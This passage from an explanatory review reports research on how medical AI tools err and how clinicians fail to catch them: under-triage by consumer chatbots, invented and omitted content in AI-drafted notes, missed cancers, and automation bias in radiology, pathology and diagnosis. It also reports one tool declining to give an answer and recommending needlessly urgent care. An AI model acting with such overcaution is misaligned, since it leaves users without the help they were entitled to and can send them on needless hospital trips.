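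Normal test results that were irrelevant to the patient's suicide risk may have had a larger effect. In one scenario, a 27-year-old described suicidal thoughts and a possible method. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when the account contained only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood results. The pattern did not hold across the other scenarios, and in one the banner appeared more often when test results were present. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that the safeguard was unpredictable.

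#### Replies and retests

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the 52% partly reflects how Ramaswamy and colleagues asked the questions. The original prompt told the tool to answer with a single letter, use only the information in the message, and choose even if it would normally ask a question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the same vignettes to six leading general-purpose models, without the added opinions or changes of race and sex. They did not retest ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region.

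With the original prompt, 17% of the six models' responses to the four emergency vignettes under-triaged the case. When the researchers rewrote the vignettes in a patient's words and let the models answer in prose, the figure rose to 50%. When the models had to answer the same rewritten messages with a single letter, it was 21%.

Much of this variation comes from converting prose into a letter. A typical prose answer to the ketoacidosis case without test results told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two AI judges scored only the main recommendation, not its conditions, so they often counted this answer as a visit within 24 to 48 hours. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of prose answers made the advice to seek more urgent care depend on information the model did not have. In real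 use the patient could reply, but the test stopped after one message.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the asthma standard. The physician who audited their results disagreed that a patient who can speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses must go to the emergency department. This objection is strongest for the version without test results, which the six models under-triaged in every format, and weaker for the version that reports raised carbon dioxide. With the original prompt, all six models sent that patient to the emergency department in all 12 runs, but ChatGPT Health did so in only three of 16, so the prompt's format cannot explain the difference.

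#### The same cases given to a tool for physicians

In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) ran the full set of 960 prompts on OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that retrieves medical literature. Two of them had also worked on the ChatGPT Health study. OpenEvidence under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies, and other people's opinions had no detectable effect on its advice (odds ratio 1.08).

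| System | Form of question and answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | Original prompt, 16 variants of each vignette | 51.6% |
| Six general-purpose models | Original prompt, one variant of each vignette | 16.7% |
| Six general-purpose models | Original wording, answer in prose | 35.4% |
| Six general-purpose models | Patient's words, answer in prose | 50.0% |
| Six general-purpose models | Patient's words, answer as one letter | 20.8% |
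| OpenEvidence | Original prompts, 16 variants of each vignette | 12.5% |

OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of emergencies when the vignettes left out test results and none when they included them. ChatGPT Health showed no such benefit. It under-triaged 56% of emergencies with test results and 47% of those without, though this difference could be due to chance.

OpenEvidence recommended overly urgent care in 68% of the cases that patients could safely watch at home. It also declined to choose an urgency level in 65 of the 960 responses, all for less urgent cases without test results. A physician can easily discount an overcautious answer or supply the missing results, but the same answer might lead a consumer at home to make an unnecessary trip to hospital. The comparison covers only two emergency scenarios and relies on earlier results for ChatGPT Health, so it doesn't establish that tools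 for physicians are safer in general.

#### Other conditions and other accounts

Similar errors appear in other tests. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). As in the asthma case, they often recognised that the patient was deteriorating badly but justified a lower urgency by pointing out that a classic sign, such as active suicidal intent, was absent. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 8% of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%.

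The way a question is framed can change whether a language model recognizes a case as urgent. In *Prompt Framing Modulates Safety in Shoulder and Elbow Red-Flag Vignettes*, researchers gave a model the same 24 dangerous cases, framed as questions from a patient, a general physician, and a specialist. The model under-triaged ten cases with the patient framing, six with the general physician framing, and three with the specialist framing. The numbers are small, but the pattern is worrying for consumer tools because patients are the least able to notice that the advice is wrong.

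Vignettes also leave out the difficulty of describing a medical problem. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a trial by Bean and colleagues in which language models assessed common medical scenarios accurately on their own, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public described the scenarios to them. Some people left out important details, and others misinterpreted the answers.

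None of these results measures harm to actual patients. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates between 2% and 17.2% and no reports of serious harm attributable to the tools. The studies it reviewed defined under-triage differently, which accounts for some of the range.

A clinician could have caught the error in the asthma case from ChatGPT Health's answer alone, because the answer mentioned the raised carbon dioxide within a few lines of the advice to wait. If the patient had never mentioned using the inhaler four times, the answer would have contained no such clue, and the clinician would have had to ask about it.

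### What a summary leaves out or adds

An AI-drafted note can hide a dangerous case by omitting a finding or by adding something false that fits the rest of the text. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) measured both kinds of error in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They had a language model write notes from transcripts of 25 primary-care consultations, using 18 different set-ups to produce 450 notes. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

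The doctors found 191 note sentences with no basis in the transcript, of which 84 were major errors. They also found 1,712 relevant transcript sentences missing from the notes, of which 286 were major omissions. That is about one major false statement for every five notes and nearly two major omissions for every three notes. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problems. Among the false statements, 43% were inventions and 30% were negations, such as recording that a patient did not have a symptom the patient had reported.

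These averages combine good and bad set-ups, so they don't describe any one product. A change to the model's instructions cut major omissions from 24 to 10 across 25 notes. Another change, which made the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, raised them to 47. Both methods can produce fluent notes, so a doctor can't tell from the writing which one a product uses. Notes written by humans also contain mistakes, with an average of at least one error and four omissions in research cited by Asgari and colleagues.

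A false statement can stay in a patient's record even after someone notices it. In July 2025 Fortune reported that a London patient without diabetes had received an invitation to diabetic eye screening. He had seen a doctor about tonsillitis, but an AI-written summary in his record listed type 2 diabetes and suspected heart disease, and gave a made-up hospital address. According to the NHS, a staff member had spotted the mistake but accidentally saved the uncorrected version.

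Checking a note thoroughly against a recording or transcript is slow. In Asgari and colleagues' data, the average consultation had 110 transcript sentences and a 29-sentence note. A doctor can check for false statements by looking for the source of each of the 29 note sentences, but to check for omissions, the doctor has to go through all 110 transcript sentences and decide which mattered. Studies of drafted text address how often doctors catch such errors in daily work.

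### Cancers that both AI and radiologists miss

The last kind of failure occurs when the disease is hard to see, even though nothing is wrong with the target or the input. The Radiological Society of North America's article *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a study in the journal *Radiology* by Sung Eun Song and colleagues. They ran commercial AI software on the mammograms of 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive breast cancers, diagnosed between 2014 and 2020.

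The software missed 14% of the cancers, or about 154. It was more likely to miss those that were small, slow-growing, in dense breast tissue or outside the usual areas. Radiologists judged that 62% of the missed cancers were actionable, meaning that the mammogram showed enough to justify further investigation, even though the software hadn't marked them. Song advises radiologists using AI to re-examine dense tissue and other areas where the software tends to fail.

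Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed, or roughly 50. If radiologists missed 15% of all the cancers and their errors were independent of the AI's, the expected overlap would be about 23. An overlap of 50 would then suggest that some cancers are hard for both to detect. The true overlap may be larger, because the study could not count cancers that both missed and nobody else had found by 2020.

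Radiologists had found the other two-thirds of the cancers the AI missed, which is more encouraging. But the researchers applied the software to existing mammograms, so the study can't show how many of those cancers radiologists would still find if they first saw that the AI had marked nothing.

Physicians and AI may share fewer errors in text-based diagnosis. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which language models' errors were more like one another than like physicians' errors. This suggests that a physician is a better check on a language model than a second model is. However, language models learn largely from text written by people, and Amoei and colleagues warn that the models may pick up the same misleading habits of thought that affect doctors. They add that a model and a doctor can both fix on first impressions but do so in different patients.

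### Where the contradicting evidence lies

The six kinds of failure differ in how far a reviewer has to look for evidence that the output is wrong.

| Failure | What contradicts the output | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia score lowered by asthma | The asthma diagnosis | On the screen if the tool displays its inputs, otherwise elsewhere in the record |
| Cost used in place of illness | Diagnoses and test results | Elsewhere in the record |
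| Sepsis score that follows suspicion | Vital signs at first, later a blood culture | Elsewhere in the record if someone has measured them, otherwise nowhere |
| Triage advice that plays danger down | The warning sign in the explanation, or a symptom the patient never mentioned | On the screen in the first case, nowhere in the second |
| Omission or falsehood in a note | The recording or transcript | Elsewhere in the record if the practice keeps it, otherwise only in people's memories |
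| Cancer missed by AI | A visible abnormality, or the result of a different test | On the screen in the first case, nowhere in the second until someone orders the test |

When the evidence is on the screen, the reviewer needs attention and medical knowledge to catch an error, but no further information. If the reviewer misses it, the review most plausibly failed, although an abnormality that is obvious in hindsight may have been hard to see at the time.

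A low score or a tidy note gives the reviewer no reason to look for contrary evidence elsewhere in the record. Whether the reviewer notices the error depends partly on how much of the record the software displays beside its output.

When no available record contains evidence of the error, even a careful reviewer who reads them all will approve the wrong output. The clinician can find the error only by gathering new evidence, for example by asking the patient another question, repeating the examination or ordering a test that the output implied was unnecessary.

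## How often do clinicians catch wrong AI readings of images and heart sounds?

In the main experiments, participants answered correctly after wrong AI output only about 20% to 65% of the time, even though they could check the original scan, tissue slide or heart recording. The AI did not cause all of these errors, because the participants would have got some of the cases wrong on their own. How much the wrong output lowered accuracy depended mostly on how often the AI was wrong and how hard those cases were.

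### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Sánchez (2026) describes the design in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each of 50 mammograms. They believed the suggestions came from a newly developed AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

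| Radiologists | Correct ratings after a right suggestion | Correct ratings after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were right, the three groups of radiologists performed almost identically, so those cases alone could not distinguish the least experienced group from the very experienced one. The very experienced group had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine.

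The table compares ratings made with wrong suggestions to ratings made with right ones, not to unaided ratings, so the 60-point fall among inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If, for example, they would have rated half of the mammograms correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their score by 30 points and wrong ones lowered it by 30. Some neighbouring BI-RADS categories lead to the same care, so not every wrong rating would have affected a patient.

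Sánchez adds that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use and that the ratings had no consequences. The experiment is still good evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists at every level of experience.

### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

When the software misses a cancer, it leaves no mark for the radiologist to disagree with, as a wrong rating would. The radiologists in Song's study found about two-thirds of the cancers that the software missed, but they did so without seeing its output. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested what happens when radiologists do see the output. Their full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

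Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial tool from Lunit, which marked every area it scored at 10 or more on a scale of suspicion from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 normal mammograms on which it raised false alarms. The AI was right about the other 32.

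On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% (ten cancers) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes the gap as 32 percent, but it is 32 percentage points, or a 45% drop from the readers' sensitivity without AI.

False alarms had the opposite effect. The readers' median specificity on those 14 normal mammograms rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI marked three areas but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them.

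All ten readers did the unaided round first. They may simply have become less willing to call women back for tests in the second round, which would explain both results, because they would then have found fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data count somewhat against this explanation, because Taib and colleagues found that the readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong.

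#### Where the readers looked

When the AI had missed a cancer, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 times without AI. On false alarms, their fixations were slightly shorter (0.54 seconds instead of 0.56), according to the researchers' abstract. AuntMinnie reports the shorter fixations for missed cancers instead, but Hall agrees with the abstract.

Taib and colleagues take these figures as a sign that readers searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right place. But fixations fell by less than one per 25-second reading, which seems too small a drop to explain the loss of four or five cancers out of 14. Some readers may have looked straight at a tumour and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

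Another eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), found that radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately when they used AI. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less time on the rest of the breast. This is efficient when the AI marks the right place, but a cancer the AI misses may lie in the tissue they now spend less time on.

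Reading times are consistent with this. Readers spent a median of 25 seconds on mammograms with no AI marks and 34 seconds on those with four or more. Part of that difference is time spent inspecting the marks, so it doesn't prove that readers hurried through the unmarked cases.

The study was small and tested only one company's software. The AI missed a cancer in 23% of the cases, far more often than it would in screening, and the readers had little experience working with AI. Radiologists who have used an accurate tool for years might defer to it more, or might have learned where it tends to fail.

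#### AI and human colleagues

Radiologists also defer to one another. Sossavi and colleagues found that second readers' odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when the opinion came from an AI as when it came from another radiologist. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

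These findings suggest that special deference to machines does not explain why clinicians miss AI errors. If a programme replaces one of its two human readers with AI, the remaining reader may even be more sceptical of the AI's readings than of a human colleague's.

### Biased predictions and heatmaps

One proposed safeguard is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that clinicians can see when it is faulty. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a December 2023 *JAMA* study, summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Hospital clinicians from 13 US states reviewed descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.

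Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. A normal AI model raised it to 75.9%, or 77.4% when the model also gave an image-based explanation of its prediction. A deliberately biased model had a larger effect, lowering accuracy to 61.7%, or 63.9% with explanations. The 2.2-point improvement from those explanations could be due to chance.

There are several likely reasons. To benefit from an explanation, clinicians have to know that a model can rely on the wrong features, recognise when it has done so, and discount its prediction. Two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. Marks on an image also show which area influenced the model, but not whether the model interpreted that area correctly. A model might highlight the right patch of lung but mislabel fluid from heart failure as pneumonia. Sánchez notes that such explanations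 are approximations made after the prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

Specialists did better in a simulation. According to the research index Human-AI Coevolution, six breast radiologists at one centre each read 200 mammograms without AI, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps, which colour the areas that most influenced the prediction. When the AI's output was deliberately wrong, automation bias affected 36.1% of decisions without heatmaps and about 17% with them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, apparently describing the same study, reports that heatmaps reduced the figure for junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0%. With heatmaps, senior readers still made a biased decision in about one in six cases with deliberately wrong output.

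Differences between the two tasks could explain the contrast. A breast radiologist who sees a heatmap centred on ordinary tissue can check that tissue immediately. Jabbour's participants were hospital clinicians who needed the patient's history and laboratory results as well as the X-ray to answer their question. But the simulation had only six readers, so a few of them could have produced much of the improvement.

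In a third experiment, heatmaps made radiographers (the professionals who take X-rays) less accurate on abnormal examinations. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, asked 94 student and qualified radiographers to judge X-ray examinations of fingers, hands and arms, first without AI, then with a heatmap, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and confidence level. On the abnormal examinations, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, whose coloured patches can evidently distract people from a fracture as well as help them find it. Accuracy rose to 72% after participants saw the diagnosis.

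### An AI that failed by degrees

A hospital's AI can also get worse after staff have learned to trust it, for example because of a software fault. Schlicker and colleagues simulated this with heart sounds and 48 participants (18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 more experienced doctors). Each participant learned that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, in four blocks of ten.

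The AI's accuracy fell from 90% in the first block to 60%, 50% and finally zero. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block, where the AI alone would have done better, to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants caught 58% of its errors. Guessing would have caught 50%, so this is a poor result for people who could replay each recording as often as they liked.

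After the experiment, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale.

#### Why answering first did not help

Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing. This group scored 52% in the last block, while the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 65%. The researchers had expected cognitive forcing to help participants resist wrong advice.

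That difference is imprecise, because each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely. A rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that answering first helps in this setting, but it doesn't establish that answering first does harm.

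In the group that committed early, first answers stayed about equally accurate across the four blocks, so the later recordings were not noticeably harder. But participants became less confident in those answers as the AI disagreed with them more often. Someone who repeatedly disagrees with a supposedly 96% accurate system can conclude either that the system has failed or that they are mishearing the hearts. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that many participants doubted themselves, which would help explain the result.

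Every participant completed the four blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, and the researchers can't separate the effect of the AI's failure in the last block from that of the mismatched display. The setting was also artificial, since a real fault might be subtler than an AI that is wrong ten times in a row.

People can lose some trust in an AI and still follow it. Rainey's system was right on only 12 of 21 examinations, and average trust among both students and qualified radiographers fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5. Their accuracy on the examinations the AI got wrong still dropped after they saw its diagnosis.

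### A more accurate AI in lung pathology

In the experiments described so far, the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested PulmoFoundation, a system that analyses digital slides of lung tissue. It predicted correctly in 97.7% of the cases in the trial.

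Eight pathologists, four senior and four junior, diagnosed 658 cases with and without the AI, at least four weeks apart. Half of them used the AI in the first round and half in the second. There were four tasks:

- deciding whether a tumour in a biopsy had begun in the lung or spread there from elsewhere
- deciding whether tissue frozen during an operation was benign or malignant, in cases that pathologists had found uncertain
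- distinguishing the two main types of non-small cell lung cancer
- working out in which organ a tumour had started

The pathologists' accuracy rose from 83.2% alone to 91.7% with the AI. Every one of them improved, and they also worked faster. Oversight therefore met the looser standard of success, but it failed the stricter one because the AI alone was right more often than the pathologists using it.

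The AI was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 readings. These came from only 15 cases, because all eight pathologists saw the same prediction for each case. Guo and colleagues counted harm only when a pathologist was right without the AI but then adopted its wrong prediction. This happened in 12 readings (0.2% of the total), while 477 (9.1%) improved from wrong to right.

The catch rate is much less reassuring. The final diagnosis was right in only 26 of the 120 readings, or 22%.

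| Diagnosis without AI | Right after the AI's wrong prediction | Wrong after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 12 | 34 |
| Wrong | 4 | 82 | 86 |
| Total | 26 | 94 | 120 |

A strict count of harm can include only the 34 readings that pathologists got right without AI. They kept the right diagnosis in 22 of these, a relative self-reliance of 65%. Chanda and colleagues found almost the same figure for physicians using a language model.

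The pathologists were also wrong alone in the other 86 readings, so their errors overlapped strongly with the AI's. If the errors had been independent, the pathologists would have been right alone in about 100 of the 120 readings, not 34. Guo and colleagues say that pathologists "adopted" the wrong prediction in 93 readings, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong alone. Three of the four tasks had only two possible answers, so any pathologist who was wrong necessarily agreed with an AI that was wrong. Most of the 93 readings therefore reflect cases that were difficult for both the pathologist and the AI, rather than deference to the AI.

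Pathologists made their unaided diagnoses in a separate session, and they do not always give the same answer twice. In 20 readings, a pathologist was right without the AI but wrong with it, even though the AI's prediction was correct. Some of the 12 strict harms may also be due to ordinary inconsistency.

All 15 of the AI's wrong predictions were in the third of cases where its confidence was lowest, but the pathologists did not see its confidence. Medical Xpress (2023) reports that Dratsch suggested showing users the probability of each output, which might have helped here. It would not have helped with one abnormal X-ray in Rainey's study, which the AI classified as normal with 99.3% confidence.

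In another pathology experiment, reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026), 28 experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue, once alone and once with AI. The AI improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct judgements at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, although it seemed to make the errors larger.

### What experience changes

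Most of these experiments suggest that experience helps people resist wrong AI answers. In Dratsch's study, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating after a wrong suggestion more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In Rainey's study, wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy from 59.0% to 49.4% and that of qualified radiographers from 68.6% to 64.3%. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis 32.7% of the time, compared with 19.3% for the qualified group. Aubreville found that pathologists with more experience or more confidence in their own ability relied less on the AI.

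Rainey's figures warrant some caution. The difference in accuracy between the two groups was not statistically significant, and participants made only 92 decisions after seeing a wrong AI diagnosis. Two in five participants took the survey on a mobile phone, and only 3% used a diagnostic workstation.

Inexperienced clinicians also gain the most when the AI is right. In Guo's trial, junior pathologists improved by 12.5 percentage points and senior ones by 4.4. This is probably because juniors have less knowledge to check the AI's answer against, whether it is right or wrong. So when a department gives trainees AI to raise their accuracy, its users are the people least able to notice its errors.

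Feeling confident doesn't make up for a lack of experience. Aubreville found that people who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more. In Guo's trial, pathologists' average confidence rose from 8.3 to 9.1 out of 10 with the AI, so a reviewer may feel sure of a diagnosis because of the AI they are supposed to be checking.

Experience may protect readers less when the AI marks nothing. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still found far fewer of the cancers that the AI missed. The study had no inexperienced group, so it can't show whether novices' detection would have fallen further. In an editorial on the study, quoted by Hall, the radiologist Paola Clauser warned that experienced readers used to an accurate system might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. In Schlicker's experiment, experience made no detectable difference.

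### Why the amount of harm differs so much

Wrong AI output turned a right answer into a wrong one in 0.2% of readings in the lung pathology trial. In Taib's mammogram experiment, the equivalent figure for missed cancers alone was about 7.5%, more than 30 times as high. Three shares determine this figure:

*harm* = *e* × *r* × *d*

Here *e* is the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *r* is the share of those cases the clinician would get right alone, and *d* is the share of those right answers that become wrong after the clinician sees the AI's output. The share *d* equals one minus relative self-reliance.

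| | Missed cancers on mammograms | Lung pathology |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (*e*) | 23% | 2.3% |
| Clinician right alone in those cases (*r*) | 71% | 28% |
| Right answers lost with the AI (*d*) | 45% | 35% |
| Harm as a share of all readings | 7.5% | 0.2% |

The mammogram figures are approximate, because they treat medians as averages and count only the net loss of cancers. But the gap between the two studies comes mainly from the AI's errors. They were about ten times as frequent in the mammogram experiment as in the lung trial, and the share that clinicians would have avoided alone was two and a half times as high. Clinicians in the mammogram experiment were only about 1.3 times as likely to give up a right answer, and with just 34 relevant readings in the lung trial, the likelihood could have been the same in both.

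The lung pathologists were therefore not much better at resisting wrong AI output. Harm was rare mainly because the AI was rarely wrong. If the AI's error rate rose to 23% and the pathologists behaved the same way, harm would rise tenfold, to about 2.3% of readings. They might become more careful as errors became more common, but Schlicker's experiment gives little reason to count on that.

Difficulty accounts for most of the remaining gap. Thirteen of the lung AI's 15 wrong predictions were in the third of cases that pathologists found hardest without AI. The cancers that Lunit's software missed were much easier for Taib's readers, who found most of them without AI. Those readers therefore had more correct answers that the AI could lead them to abandon, but better checking could also catch more of the cancers.

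Checking an image can reveal an AI error only if the evidence against the AI's reading is visible in it. Most of the missed cancers were visible on the mammograms, since readers had found them six weeks earlier, so a more thorough search could have caught them. In the lung trial, pathologists working alone were right in 16 of 24 readings where the AI misjudged whether a biopsied tumour had begun in the lung, but in only nine of 56 where it named the wrong organ of origin. Pathologists in ordinary practice may order extra stains to help settle such questions, and looking longer at the original slide can't replace those stains.

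Guo and colleagues also propose using PulmoFoundation to help decide whether to order five stains that distinguish the two main types of lung cancer. In their test on consecutive patients, confident predictions would have made 44.5% of those orders unnecessary. About 3.4% of the skipped stains would have contradicted the prediction, although the researchers argue that the rest of the panel would compensate for some of these errors. Skipping the stains would also remove evidence from pathologists on the task where they caught the fewest wrong predictions. Without the stains, they reached the right final diagnosis in only two of 24 readings where the AI was wrong.

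## How often do physicians catch wrong diagnostic advice from language models?

Physicians miss many of the diagnostic errors that language models make, even though a model usually gives reasons and sometimes sources, which leaves more to check than a mark on a scan does. In the experiment with the most complete counts, on dermatology questions, physicians ended up with the right answer in only about a third of the cases that the model got wrong.

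### Planted errors in six written cases

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, which *NEJM AI* published in 2026. According to their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using conventional resources and optional recommendations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

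For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to spot them, according to the trial record reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*. The control group saw GPT-4o's recommendations for the same cases without planted errors, and no group worked without AI.

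The main outcome was a score for reasoning. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), explains how physicians earned points on each case:

- one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three
- up to two points for the findings that supported each diagnosis, and up to two for the findings against it
- up to two points for the final diagnosis
- up to two points for each of three next steps

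If graders applied these rules once per diagnosis, the maximum score was 23 points, and the final diagnosis was worth only two. A physician could therefore get the final diagnosis wrong and still score well, so the researchers also reported results for the final diagnosis separately. Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from.

| | Advice without planted errors | Advice with planted errors | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
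|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Final diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The effect of reading a wrong recommendation was probably larger than 14 points. If the averages cover all six cases, as the registration implies, and the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, reasoning scores on those three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians in the flawed-advice group may never have seen an error.

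These averages don't give a catch rate, because they don't show how many of the planted errors each physician rejected. The gap between the groups also combines the harm of wrong advice with the loss of right advice, as in Dratsch's mammogram experiment. In an earlier American trial, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning compared with conventional resources. If correct advice added equally little in Pakistan, most of the gap came from the harm of wrong advice. But the physicians in Pakistan had far more training in using a language model, and may have gained more from its correct advice.

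The training did not fully protect them from the errors. Every participant had received it, so the trial can't show whether it helped.

### Would a colleague's wrong advice have done the same?

The trial's researchers had registered a plan to interpret a larger gap between the groups as stronger automation bias. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that wrong information misleads people whatever its source, so the result does not necessarily show a bias towards machines.

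Wrong suggestions can also mislead physicians when no AI is involved. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021), 44 physicians assessed a simulated patient with a heart attack. In one group, the patient mentioned that his family doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). Only 65% of these physicians made the right diagnosis, compared with 95% of those who heard no suggestion. Among medical students, the figure fell from 92% to 27%. However, 21 of the 23 physicians who heard the suggestion either made the right diagnosis or ordered a heart tracing (ECG), which would probably have exposed the mistake. Studies that use written cases seldom give physicians this chance to correct a wrong diagnosis.

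Wrong suggestions from colleagues don't always mislead. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave medical interns referral letters with a right diagnosis, a wrong one or none. The interns scored 0.51 out of 1 with a wrong suggestion and 0.46 with no suggestion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They did consider fewer diagnoses when the letter suggested one, whether it was right or wrong. Staal and colleagues propose that beginners resist wrong suggestions because they reason more deliberately, but the family doctor's suggestion badly misled Meyer's students, who were also beginners.

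To settle the objection, a trial would need a group that received the same flawed text but was told a human colleague had written it. It would be evidence of a bias towards machines if physicians did worse when the text appeared to come from ChatGPT, whereas if they did equally badly, the cause would be a general tendency to accept suggestions. Another group, given no advice, would show how many of the errors were due to the flawed text.

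*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) compared advice labelled as human with advice labelled as AI for chest X-rays, and appears to be the experiment on identical advice that Sánchez cites. Its 265 physicians each saw eight cases, two of them with wrong advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but half of the physicians believed it came from an AI. Wrong advice harmed the physicians' diagnoses equally under either label. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they followed it just as much. Among the internal and emergency physicians, 42% gave a wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice, as did 28% of the radiologists.

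This supports the objection, although the experiment predates ChatGPT and used brief advice. The label can also matter. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, a follow-up with the same materials but only correct advice, physicians were more accurate when they believed the advice came from an AI.

#### A comparison with hidden advice

A physician and a language model can also make the same mistake independently. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose cases were deliberately difficult. A diagnostic assistant built on GPT-4o followed every conversation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some of them.

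When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where they could see its suggestion, compared with 38.8% where the suggestion was hidden. The 17-point difference is the best estimate of how much seeing the suggestion increased these errors, but it could be due to chance. As in the lung pathology trial, doctors would have made most of the matching errors without seeing the advice.

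The assistant still helped overall. The right diagnosis appeared among the doctors' top three in 74.6% of assisted consultations and 62.3% of unassisted ones. However, the doctors without the assistant could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes it.

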